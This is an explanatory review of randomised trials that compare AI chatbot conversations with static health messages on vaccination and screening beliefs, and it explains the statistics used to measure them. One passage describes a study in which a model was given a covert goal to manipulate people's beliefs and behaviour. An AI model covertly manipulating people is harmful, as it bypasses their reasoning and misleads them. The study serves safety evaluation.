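# AI Chatbot Conversations and Static Public-Health Messages: How Their Effects on Health Beliefs Are Measured and Compared

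## What these experiments compare

Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether talking with an AI chatbot changes what people believe about their health or what they plan to do about it. Several of these experiments compare the chatbot with the kind of material that health agencies already publish, such as leaflets, web pages, fact sheets and videos. Most of the direct comparisons concern vaccination and cancer screening.

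*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbot conversations with official written material about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and several other cancers. The study recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were unvaccinated or whose children's vaccination status they did not know. Some parents read roughly 600 words of their own country's official material on the vaccine. Others spent at least three minutes typing to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination. In one sample conversation, a parent wrote that their daughter had not been offered the vaccine and that they thought schools gave it. The chatbot confirmed that many schools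 do and suggested checking with the school or a doctor. The British official page has much the same information in a table, though a parent might stop reading before reaching it.

An AI dialogue is a typed exchange of several turns between a person and a chatbot. A static message has the same content for everyone who sees it, such as an official health page, a video, or a single text that an AI wrote in advance. A head-to-head comparison is a trial that randomly assigns people to an AI dialogue or a static message on the same health topic.

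### How a chatbot comes to argue for a vaccine

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers fit its parameters, which are internal numbers, to a very large amount of text. In these trials, the persuasive goal comes from a prompt, a set of instructions that the participant does not see. The prompt in the HPV trial contained instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to "very effectively persuade parents" to have their child vaccinated. The model was also to open with the concern that the parent had rated highest in an earlier survey, correct mistaken beliefs about HPV, and keep the conversation going in simple language. Each time the parent sent a message, the software gave the model this prompt and the whole conversation so far, so its reply could address what the parent had just typed.

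A chatbot's output also varies by chance. In *Working with AI to persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, a model released in 2020, the same prompt twice. The prompt included two example messages and told the model to persuade someone to get a coronavirus vaccine. One run produced a usable paragraph about protecting other people and getting back to work and travel. The other produced a sentence advising the reader to take information from the vaccine insert to their health care provider, which gave no reason to get vaccinated. Newer models rarely fail so badly, but their output still varies. Unlike people given the same leaflet, no two people in a trial's chatbot group get quite the same conversation.

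Older vaccine chatbots worked from a script. *Efficacy, Usability, and Acceptability of a Chatbot for Promoting COVID-19 Vaccination* tested one from Hong Kong called "Vac Chat, Fact Check". Users typed a menu number or a keyword such as "allergy", and the program generally followed a decision tree to a stored answer. Separate language software handled greetings and thank-yous. Other chatbots let people browse common questions or type their own. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* describes one of these, ChatSure, which Thailand's Ministry of Public Health developed with several partners.

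A scripted chatbot lets a health agency have experts check every answer before anyone sees it, but it has no prepared answer to a question that nobody foresaw. A language model can respond to such a question, though it may get the facts wrong.

### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour

A health belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that the HPV vaccine is safe or that a child of twelve is too young to need it. An attitude is a general leaning for or against something, an intention is a plan to act, and a behaviour is the act itself. These do not always go together. A parent may accept that the vaccine is safe but see no hurry, or may intend to book an appointment and never do so.

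Sehgal and colleagues measured several points along this chain. Parents rated how much each of 13 reasons for not vaccinating mattered to them, including side effects and the child not being sexually active. They also gave an intention score from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to vaccinate the child within twelve months. They reported 15 and 45 days later whether the child had received the vaccine. Getting a child vaccinated takes time, money and access to a doctor, which a message does not provide. "Vaccination is more than a communication problem," Alison Buttenheim, one of the researchers, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*.

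Published papers use these labels more loosely. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, asked people how strongly they agreed with five statements, including that the vaccines are safe and that getting vaccinated is important. They counted all five as attitudes, although the statement about safety is a belief in the sense above. The wording of the question is therefore a better guide to what a study measured than the name of the outcome.

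### Random assignment and the choice of comparison

If users of an agency's vaccine chatbot are keener on vaccination than other people, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or people who were already keen may have been more likely to use it. Random assignment addresses the second possibility. In the HPV trial, a computer shuffled the list of eligible parents and divided it into four nearly equal groups, so only chance decided which group each parent joined. The groups' average intention scores at the start were between about 26 and 30. If randomly assigned groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the cause is what they received.

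But the size of that difference also depends on what the comparison group receives, which can vary a great deal. In *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, Kraiss, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2023) analysed 172 trials of programmes to help people quit smoking. Their earlier work had found that differences in the support given to comparison groups could account for quit rates from 8% to 23% in those groups. A programme after which 25% of smokers quit would therefore seem to add 17 percentage points if the comparison group's quit rate was 8%, but only two if it was 23%. More elaborate programmes had typically been tested against more elaborate support, which made them look less effective than they were. Kraiss and colleagues re-estimated the programmes' effects relative to no support, and found individual counselling by a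 psychologist about twice as effective and self-help material 1.33 times as effective.

For chatbots, the comparison group settles which of three questions a trial can answer.

To test whether an intervention has any effect, researchers compare it with a no-message control, a group that answers the same survey questions but receives no persuasive health content. This accounts for changes caused by the passage of time or by answering the same question twice. Some researchers instead use an unrelated-conversation control, in which people chat with the same AI about another subject. This also accounts for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. Both controls are easy to outperform, and even a competent paragraph about a vaccine would probably do so.

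Testing whether a chatbot works better than what agencies already use requires a fair comparison with real official material. In a French trial of a scripted COVID-19 chatbot, Altay and colleagues found that about five minutes with the chatbot improved attitudes and intentions more than the control did. As Brand and Stafford point out, the control was 90 words of standard text from a government website. People in the chatbot group saw more information, spent longer on it, and could read about why they should trust the source, which the control text did not address. Any of these differences might have produced the result.

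Whether the conversation adds anything is the hardest question to test, because both groups need the same content and only one should get the exchange. Brand and Stafford came close to this with the French material. They recruited 716 British adults who had earlier said they were against COVID-19 vaccination or neutral about it. Everyone read four of 20 question-and-answer dialogues, each 200 to 500 words long. One group chose which questions to read and the other got a random selection. Across both groups, the share who did not intend to be vaccinated fell from 53% to 44%, about as much as in the French chatbot group. Choosing the questions made no detectable difference.

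This is decent evidence that the content of the dialogues mattered more than the ability to choose questions. But nobody in the British study could type freely, so it tested the choice of questions rather than full conversation. Every participant also read some dialogues, so there was no control group for the nine-point fall, and part of it might have happened anyway.

*Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, a set of recommendations for stroke rehabilitation research, likewise advises choosing a comparison that fits the research question and controls for the treatment's "active ingredients." A trial can include several comparisons. The HPV trial compared the chatbot with both no message and the official web page, so it can show whether the chatbot works and whether it works better than the page. It cannot isolate the effect of the conversation, because the chatbot's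 text also differed from the page in wording and content, and its prompt included each parent's main worry.

### From scripted menus to open conversation

Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching what users typed to preprogrammed rules. Sixty years later, vaccine chatbots still worked in much the same way. In *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, Passanante, Pertwee and colleagues (2023) searched 13 databases for evaluations published before August 2022 and found seven papers on six chatbots. One chatbot ran entirely on rules and another mostly on rules. Two could process ordinary language, but only one of them could also generate it. The other two were "Wizard of Oz" simulations, in which a hidden person operated the supposed chatbot.

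Every study in the review that measured attitudes or intentions found some improvement, but this is weak evidence. Only the French study was a randomised controlled trial. The median sample was 142 people, one simulated chatbot had been tried on groups of 18 and 24, and follow-up lasted a few weeks at most. Passanante and colleagues also saw some evidence that chatbots did better than "the same information provided through static text", citing the French trial. That description does not fit the trial, because its control text was only 90 words long.

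Their search closed about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Early research on language models and vaccines did not involve conversation either. Karinshak and colleagues had GPT-3 write short COVID-19 vaccination messages, picked out the best, and showed them to people alongside messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Participants rated the GPT-3 messages as more effective and better argued, but they liked messages less when these were labeled as written by AI. The study compared one text with another and mostly measured opinions about the messages, which can be favorable even when a person remains just as hesitant about vaccination.

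Single messages are much easier to test than conversations. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that single messages still dominate research on AI persuasion across all subjects. Trials with several turns came later, and in health they include the HPV trial above and a trial in Chinese schools reported in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

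Such trials are a small part of a large literature. Wang, RW and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, sorted 286 studies available by July 2025 into ten purposes, from answering health questions to clinical decision support. None of the ten is persuasion. The closest is preventive and transitional care, with 16 studies, 11 of which assessed the chatbot's output. Across all 286 studies, 184 assessed output, for example for accuracy or readability. Only 45 had people interact with a chatbot under a research protocol, and some of those people were students practising on virtual patients, so the collection contains at most 45 studies of persuasive dialogue, and probably fewer. The number in the field may be somewhat higher than the review implies, because Wang and colleagues excluded preprints and anything not in English.

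### Who needs the answer

Chatbot use has grown faster than this evidence. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found in a June 2026 poll that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 World Health Organization survey in which half the countries in the organization's European Region had introduced chatbots for patient engagement.

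An agency deciding whether to deploy a chatbot already has a web page, so it needs to weigh the chatbot's gain over that page against the cost of building and supervising it. Passanante and colleagues found no study that reported costs. A chatbot that is only as effective as the page might still be worth having if more people are willing to use it. Neil Sehgal raised this possibility in the Penn Engineering article, doubting that every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC page. Trials that require a minimum time from everyone cannot show whether more people would use a chatbot, because they measure what happens once people are paying attention.

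The other interested group is people who worry about mass influence. A printed leaflet can reach millions of people but cannot reply to them, and until recently a persuasive conversation needed a human persuader. A language model can now hold such conversations on a mass scale, and a different prompt could make it argue against a vaccine, unless its developer's safeguards prevent this. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this danger in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a covert goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health, while a control group read static information cards. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting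 facts. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, and the results varied by topic and country.

The cards in that experiment favoured one option over the other, as the model did. The comparison therefore measures how much more a biased conversation moves people than a biased leaflet does. That seems the right baseline for this worry, since biased leaflets are already cheap to make.

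## How change is measured

In the HPV trial, the chatbots raised parents' intention scores but had no detectable effect on their general hesitancy about vaccines, their donations to a vaccine charity or the number who reported vaccinating their child. Whether such a trial counts as a success depends on which outcome the researchers treat as primary and how they score people's answers.

### Outcomes, from beliefs to vaccination records

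Confidence in a stated belief is the outcome furthest from action. A participant states a belief, such as that the HPV vaccine is too new to trust, and rates how sure they are of it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. This measure suits chatbots because they can respond to that exact belief. But people usually have more than one reason for what they do. Noels and colleagues describe a study by Karakaş and Jaeger in which talking to a language model weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary or natural, but not that it is nice or normal. Someone who no longer thinks meat is necessary may well keep eating it because they still find it nice.

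Researchers can also write a list of false claims themselves and ask everyone how much they agree with each one. This makes people's answers easier to compare, though a claim that hardly anyone believed at the start leaves little room for improvement. Agreement can also fall because people have become more skeptical of all claims, true or false, so the list needs some true statements too.

Another measure is how important people consider a reason. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) asked American adults who had never had colorectal cancer screening how much each of 13 reasons for putting it off mattered to them. None of the 13 ratings changed detectably, although intentions to get screened rose. One possible explanation is that a belief can change without affecting how important the reason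 seems. For example, a person can learn that a test rarely causes harm and still rate harm as a very important consideration.

Hesitancy scales combine several questions into one score, which reduces the noise from any single answer. The HPV trial used PACV-5, a five-question version of the Parent Attitudes about Childhood Vaccines survey, which measures wariness of childhood vaccines in general. A chatbot may convince a parent that the HPV vaccine prevents cancer without making them less wary of other vaccines, so an unchanged PACV-5 score after a three-minute conversation about HPV is weak evidence that the conversation had no effect.

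Most trials rely on intention scores, which concern a particular act and take seconds to collect. Their main weakness is the demand effect, in which people guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers. In the HPV trial, Sehgal and colleagues tried to reduce this by collecting baseline answers about a week before the intervention, so that parents' earlier scores would not be fresh in their minds. In the colorectal trial, participants gave both scores in one sitting. The researchers point out that demand effects matter most in comparisons with the no-message group, which read a story about a cat and a dog. People who read a page promoting screening can guess the study's purpose as easily as people who talk to a chatbot promoting it.

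Intention scores collected at follow-up can also partly reflect behaviour. At the follow-ups in the HPV trial, parents who said their child had received the vaccine skipped the intention question and got a score of 100. Leaving those parents out did not change the findings.

Clicks and donations take a little time or money. The HPV trial offered American parents a link to a pharmacy's vaccine scheduling page, and offered all parents the chance to give part of their pay to an immunisation charity. Clicks were so rare that the comparison was nearly useless. Nobody who had read the official material clicked, so a sensible ratio could not be calculated. A parent who means to vaccinate may also phone the doctor instead of clicking. A donation shows support for vaccination in general rather than a decision about one's own child. Effects on such outcomes tend to be modest. In experiments by Matz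 and colleagues that Noels and colleagues review, messages matched to people's personalities had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on how persuasive they found the messages.

Trials measure self-reported uptake by asking participants directly whether the vaccination happened. People may misremember or may want to look responsible. The Dutch study *Determinants of HPV vaccination intentions among Dutch girls and their mothers* checked some participants' answers against the national vaccine register, which few online trials can do. It also counted a girl as vaccinated only if she had received all three injections then required. A trial that counts the first dose will report higher uptake from the same families. Timing also matters, because a parent who intends to act within twelve months may still do so after a 45-day follow-up.

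Recorded uptake doesn't rely on people's memory, but the measured effect depends on which records the researchers can see. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports the effects of text reminders sent to patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian health system. The first reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 3.57 percentage points within four weeks, but the gain was only 2.1 points when the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from people who would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere. Part of an effect can also come from people getting vaccinated sooner than they otherwise would have. A second reminder raised vaccinations anywhere by 1.0 point after two weeks, but by four weeks the difference had shrunk to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

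### Whether intentions predict vaccination

Few chatbot trials have vaccination records, so a lot depends on how far an intention score can stand in for them.

Intentions predict well who will get vaccinated. *Effect of COVID-19 Pandemic on Influenza Vaccination Intention* cites earlier research on health workers in which the odds of getting a flu vaccine were 15.5 times as high among those who intended to, and evidence that the gap between intention and behaviour is narrower for vaccination than for other health behaviours. *To Get Vaccinated, or Not to Get Vaccinated, That Is the Question* cites research in which intention explained up to 58% of the variation in uptake of flu, HPV and swine flu vaccines. Screening looks similar in an English study cited by the colorectal paper. Of 922 people who intended to have a flexible sigmoidoscopy (an examination of the lower bowel) and whose attendance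 could be checked, 79.9% attended.

The middle of the scale is harder to interpret than the ends. In *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of people who had said they would get the vaccine got it, compared with 56% of the undecided and 22% of those who had said they would not.

The number of people who act also depends heavily on circumstances. Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, surveyed 918 Polish people in February 2021 and again that August, and found that many who had been undecided or opposed had since got vaccinated. Smith, Sim and colleagues (2023), in *Psychosocial factors affecting COVID-19 vaccine uptake in the UK*, found that more people got the vaccine than had said they intended to. Poland and the UK were both running mass vaccination campaigns at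 the time.

For HPV vaccination, by contrast, more parents usually say they are willing to vaccinate than go on to do so. The review *Health beliefs and parental responses to human papillomavirus vaccination* covers studies from the Middle East, several of which found that more than 70% of parents were willing. Measured uptake was far lower. In one study from the United Arab Emirates, 9.8% of mothers had vaccinated their daughters, and two parents in a Turkish sample of 1,000 had vaccinated their children. These figures indicate the gap only roughly, because they come from different samples and access to the vaccine varies. A Canadian study that followed the same parents over time, *Psychosocial determinants of parental human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine decision-making for sons*, found that most did not carry out the steps they had planned towards vaccination.

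If 56% of undecided people and 96.5% of willing people get vaccinated, it does not follow that a chatbot that makes an undecided person willing adds about 40 percentage points to their chance of vaccination. People who were already willing may differ in other ways: they may have held their view for years, have a regular doctor, or come from a family where everyone gets vaccinated. A short conversation that shifts someone's view by a few points changes none of these circumstances, and the shift may fade.

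Two pairs of studies tested this more directly by measuring how the same messages affected intentions online and vaccination in the field. Dai and colleagues varied whether their reminder invited patients to "claim your dose" and whether it included a two-minute video correcting misconceptions. In online experiments with 3,181 people, the video raised intentions slightly and the wording made no detectable difference. Among patients at UCLA Health, the wording raised vaccination by 1.09 percentage points and the video made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because fewer than 21% of the patients who received the link watched it.

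*Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with COVID-19 boosters. Adding information about the booster, or praise for having had the earlier doses, to a plain reminder raised online participants' intentions to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants also rated the fuller messages as more persuasive. The researchers then checked the vaccination records of 111,126 patients who had received either the plain reminder or one of the fuller messages. The fuller messages had no detectable effect on uptake, which ranged from 0.12 percentage points below that of the plain reminder to 0.30 points above it.

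These were one-way text messages, so a conversation might do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the message with the larger effect on intentions will also lead to more vaccinations.

### The regression

Suppose a trial compares a chatbot with a leaflet and has an intention score from each person before and after. The standard analysis fits this equation to the answers:

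post = a + b × baseline + t × group + error

Baseline is a person's score before using the chatbot or reading the leaflet, and post is their score afterwards. Group is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for leaflet readers. Software calculates the values of a, b and t that bring the predicted post scores as close as possible to the real ones, and error is the remaining difference for each person. The value of b shows how much of a starting difference lasts. If b is 0.8, two people in the same group who started 10 points apart will on average finish 8 points apart.

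The number that matters is t. Take one person from each group with the same baseline score. The terms a and b × baseline are identical for both people, so their predicted scores differ only by t. This is the baseline-adjusted difference, and for the trial as a whole it equals

t = difference in average post scores − b × difference in average baseline scores

Here is an invented trial with 200 people in each group.

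| Invented trial | Chatbot | Leaflet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average baseline score | 28 | 33 | −5 |
| Average post score | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Raw change | 14 | 7 | 7 |

By chance, the chatbot group started 5 points lower than the leaflet group. Comparing only the final scores puts the chatbot group 2 points ahead but ignores its lower start. Comparing the raw changes puts it 7 points ahead, which overstates the chatbot's effect. Low scores tend to rise a little anyway, because some people happened to answer lower than usual the first time. If b is 0.8, the regression gives t = 2 − 0.8 × (−5) = 6. This means that leaflet readers who had started at 28, as the chatbot group did, would have finished at about 36, compared with the chatbot group's 42.

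In the colorectal trial, for example, the group that read the expert-written page happened to start about six points below the chatbot group on intention to take a stool test. The chatbot's estimated advantage over the page was about six points in the regression and about five when Sehgal and colleagues compared raw changes.

### Cohen's d

Trials use different scales, so researchers often divide t by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

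d = t ÷ standard deviation

The same result can give different values of d, depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. In the invented trial, suppose the baseline scores have a standard deviation of 35. After the regression accounts for each person's baseline and group, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 20, which is called the residual standard deviation. Dividing by the residual standard deviation gives d = 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30, while dividing by the baseline standard deviation gives d = 6 ÷ 35 = 0.17. By the usual rule of thumb, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, only the first reaches the threshold for a small effect.

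Either standard deviation is acceptable. The baseline one measures how much people's intentions differed before the intervention, while the residual one measures the variation that their earlier answers don't explain. The HPV and colorectal papers both describe their d as using the residual standard deviation, which makes their effects look larger than the baseline one would. For example, the chatbot's effect on stool-test intention in the colorectal trial was d = 0.64, but would have been about 0.42 with the baseline standard deviation.

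The gap between the two versions grows as baseline scores predict later scores better. In the colorectal trial, the regressions explained about 76% of the variance in people's later intention to have a colonoscopy. The remaining 24% corresponds to a standard deviation about half the original (the square root of 0.24 is 0.49), which fits the published figures of 17.0 for the residuals and 34.4 at baseline. A trial that asks the same question twice in one sitting will therefore tend to report a larger d than one that waits weeks, even if the effect in points is the same.

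Cohen's d, which divides the difference between groups by the standard deviation, can exaggerate how fast an effect fades if the standard deviation grows between measurements. In the HPV trial, the official material's lead over no message fell from 13.5 points immediately afterwards to 5.9 points at 45 days, so 44% of it remained. Measured by d, the lead fell from 0.53 to 0.17, so only 32% remained. The published figures imply that the standard deviation used to calculate d rose from about 25 to about 34. When two results use the same 0–100 scale, comparing the difference in points is safer.

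### Four common misreadings

Percentage points and per cent are easy to mix up. Among UCLA Health patients who got no reminder, 7.20% booked a vaccination within six days. The reminder added 6.07 percentage points, or about six more bookings for every 100 patients. Because the starting figure was low, this was an increase of 84%. The same reminder raised the vaccination rate by 3.57 points from a starting figure of 13.89%, an increase of 26%. Points on an intention score measure how strongly people intend to act, so a six-point rise does not mean that 6% more people intend to act. Changes in belief ratings can also be ambiguous. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI dialogue produced a "20% reduction" in belief in a conspiracy theory. A rating of 80 would fall to 64 if the 20% is relative, or to 60 if it means 20 points on the scale.

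Another mistake is to conclude that one message worked better than another because only the first beat the control group. Two results can be close to each other and still fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff, so the messages have to be compared directly. At 45 days in the HPV trial, the official material had a statistically significant lead over no message (p = 0.002), and the default chatbot narrowly missed one (p = 0.053). The direct comparison between them gave p = 0.28, so the trial does not establish that the official material's effect lasted longer than the chatbot's.

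A non-significant difference does not prove that two interventions work equally well, because a small trial will often miss a real difference. Showing that they are about equally effective requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. With the usual 5% error rate on each side, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits entirely inside the margin.

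In another invented trial, one chatbot outperforms another by 1 point, with a standard error of 2 points. (The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the trial with new people.) The difference is far from statistically significant, and its 90% confidence interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. If the equivalence margin is 4 points, the trial does not show equivalence, because a difference of 4.3 points remains plausible. With four times as many people, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from −0.6 to 2.6, so the same 1-point difference would meet the test for equivalence.

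The result also depends on the equivalence margin, which is a matter of judgement. In the colorectal trial, Sehgal and colleagues compared the chatbot with a single AI-written message using a margin of 0.20 residual standard deviations, or 3.4 points for colonoscopy and 4.3 for stool tests. They added this test after the trial, and it did not establish equivalence for either type of screening. With a margin of 0.20 baseline standard deviations, or nearly 7 points, both comparisons would have shown equivalence. A margin is easier to defend if it is set in points rather than standard deviations, and chosen in advance because a smaller difference would not affect what a health agency does.

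Finally, an average gain of 6 points could mean that everyone moved up by 6, or that ten people in every hundred moved up by 60 while the rest did not change. The second is probably better for an agency that wants more vaccinations. Scores in the HPV trial rose by an average of 9.2 points across all groups, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25. Some of that spread comes from people answering inconsistently.

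Counting how many people move from 50 or below to above 50 helps to tell these cases apart. If everyone moves up by 6 points, only those who started at 50 or just below cross that threshold. If ten people move up by 60, all ten cross it. The count still needs a comparison group. It also depends on where the threshold is set, since it includes a person who goes from 49 to 51 but not one who goes from 5 to 45. The colorectal researchers therefore repeated their count with thresholds of 25 and 75, and found broadly similar effects.

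The researchers reported the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Among people who started at 50 or below, the single AI message multiplied the odds of crossing the line for colonoscopy by 4.4. To illustrate the effect, the researchers assumed that 20% of people would cross without any message, which gives about 3,200 extra people per 10,000. But in their own no-message group, the odds of crossing were only about 0.03, so roughly 3% of people crossed. At that baseline, the same odds ratio gives about 900 extra people per 10,000. That is still a lot of people for one page of text, though they changed only their stated intentions.

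### When people drop out

Randomly assigned groups may stop being comparable if more people drop out of one than another, a problem called differential attrition. Chatbot trials are prone to this because typing takes more effort than reading. In the HPV trial, more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups than the no-message group, mostly because some parents opened the survey but never finished the conversation.

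A chatbot can appear to change beliefs when it has no average effect, if people who resent its advice leave before the final question. In an invented example, a leaflet group and a chatbot group each have 100 people, all with a baseline score of 30. In each group, 80 people rise to 35 and 20 who resent the advice fall to 10, so the true average stays at 30. All the leaflet readers answer the final question, but the 20 resentful chatbot users close the window before answering it. The remaining 80 average 35, so the chatbot appears to have raised scores by five points. This false gain equals the share of people who left multiplied by the difference in average final score between those who stayed and those who left, here 0.2 × 25 = 5. Adjusting for baseline scores in the regression cannot correct it, because everyone started with the same score.

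An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so it needs a way to handle missing answers. Three methods are common.

Carrying the baseline forward assumes that people who left did not change. In the example, the 20 leavers would each get a score of 30, lowering the chatbot group's average to 34. Four of the five false points remain, because the leavers had become more negative. The colorectal researchers used this method as a check for the 45 people who did not finish, and their results barely changed. About 6% of the chatbot group left that trial. Even if they would have scored 40 points below everyone else, the false gain would be only about two points.

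Multiple imputation fills in each missing answer with a plausible one, based on people similar to the person who left. It does this many times so that the final result reflects the uncertainty of the guesses. In the HPV trial, Sehgal and colleagues created 50 completed versions of the data, using each parent's earlier intentions, hesitancy and background. They also used any answers the parent gave in other survey rounds, which is useful for parents who skipped one survey and came back for a later one.

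Inverse weighting leaves missing answers blank and gives more weight to the finishers who are most like the people who dropped out. Suppose a group starts with 50 sceptics and only 30 finish. Their chance of finishing was 0.6, so each finisher counts as 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67 people, and together the 30 represent the original 50. The HPV researchers used this method to check their imputation.

Imputation and weighting both work well if the recorded information explains who left. They can't correct for the loss of the resentful people in the example, who looked like everyone else until the conversation began. Imputation would give them scores of about 35, and the false gain would remain. This is a particular worry for chatbot trials, where the conversation itself may drive people away. Researchers can limit the problem when they design the trial, by letting people leave the conversation early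 and still asking them the final question.

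## Studies with no static health message to compare

Some trials of AI dialogue include no leaflet, web page or video to compare with the chatbot. They test whether people's answers change after they talk with it. The best-known design for these trials comes from research on conspiracy theories.

### The conspiracy-belief experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could argue people out of a conspiracy theory. American participants described a theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who rated it 50 or higher. They randomly assigned 60% of participants to three rounds of conversation in which the model,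 given each person's explanation and rating beforehand, argued against the theory. The other 40% had three rounds with the model about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

In the originally published results, belief in the first experiment fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued about their theory than among the controls. Belief fell by about 21% from its starting level in the first group and 1% in the controls, so the "20% reduction" often quoted for this research is relative. A second experiment with new participants found a difference of 12.3 points. Some of the theories concerned health, and the difference was 11.8 points among people who had chosen one about the COVID-19 pandemic. When the researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, the effect had not detectably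 shrunk, although nearly a third of both groups had dropped out by the second follow-up.

The first experiment's Cohen's d was 1.15, far above any in the HPV trial. This is partly because all participants started in the top half of the scale, which limits how much scores can vary. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with 25 or more in the HPV trial.

These figures may still change slightly. In 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about problems under review. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. These data cover 2,044 people with complete answers,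 down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The controls chatted with the same model, so the experiments strongly test whether the argument had any effect. Costello and colleagues suspected that standard rebuttals fail because believers in the same conspiracy theory rely on different evidence, whereas the model could address each person's own evidence. The experiments could not test this because no participant read a standard rebuttal. The model's replies were often hundreds of words long, and similar text on a page might also have persuaded people.

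### Three health studies

*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had no control group. American undergraduates, in return for course credit, used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. Of the 217 students who opened the study, 149 completed it. Their average score for flu-vaccine misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a 7-point scale, and their attitude towards flu vaccination improved from 5.84 to 6.18. Their score for climate misconceptions was 2.20 both before and after.

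The climate result makes the flu result a little more convincing. If students had just given lower ratings to anything that sounded like a myth the second time, their climate misconceptions should have fallen too. But those misconceptions had less room to fall because their score, 2.20, was already near the bottom of the scale. Support for climate action rose by 0.23 points while climate misconceptions stayed the same. ChatGPT's arguments might explain that rise, but so might students wanting to give the expected answer.

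Zhang, Cheung and Cheng, a Hong Kong team, applied the conspiracy design to health in *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*. They recruited 292 people aged 18 to 40 in the United Kingdom and the United States. Half had three rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about a health misconception they had chosen and agreed with. The other half discussed AI ethics in education. In the first group, agreement with the misconception fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%, with d above 0.90 for both.

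That is about twice the percentage fall in the conspiracy experiments, possibly because people hold many health misconceptions loosely and have never heard the case against them. But the trial's abstract gives neither the starting ratings nor the change in the control group, so it is hard to say how far the conversation moved people. A fall of about 47% could be from 90 to 48 or from 60 to 32.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a trial of 180 American parents who were hesitant about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). All had rated their intention to vaccinate at 6 or lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Half viewed four panels of information about the vaccine, with a timer that prevented skipping, and then had a motivational interview with a language model. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling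 that draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of arguing with them. The other parents viewed panels about child car seats and chatted about those. After adjustment for baseline scores, intention was 1.03 points higher in the MMR group (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.34). A follow-up with a separate sample of 66 people found a difference of 1.09 points.

The car-seat group was a careful control because it matched both the panels and the chat. But the MMR panels were also a static message, and the trial could not separate their effect from that of the interview. The gain of 1.03 on a scale six points wide is equivalent to about 17 points out of 100. In the HPV trial, the group given only official written material scored 13.5 points higher immediately afterwards than the group given no message. The trials involved different vaccines and different parents, so the comparison is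 rough, but the panels could well have produced most of the gain. To find out, the researchers would have needed one group that saw only the panels and another that had only the interview.

Unlike the Chinese school trial by Hou and colleagues, these three studies did not measure whether anyone got vaccinated. Wardle (2026) observes that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term changes in attitude.

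### Regression to the mean

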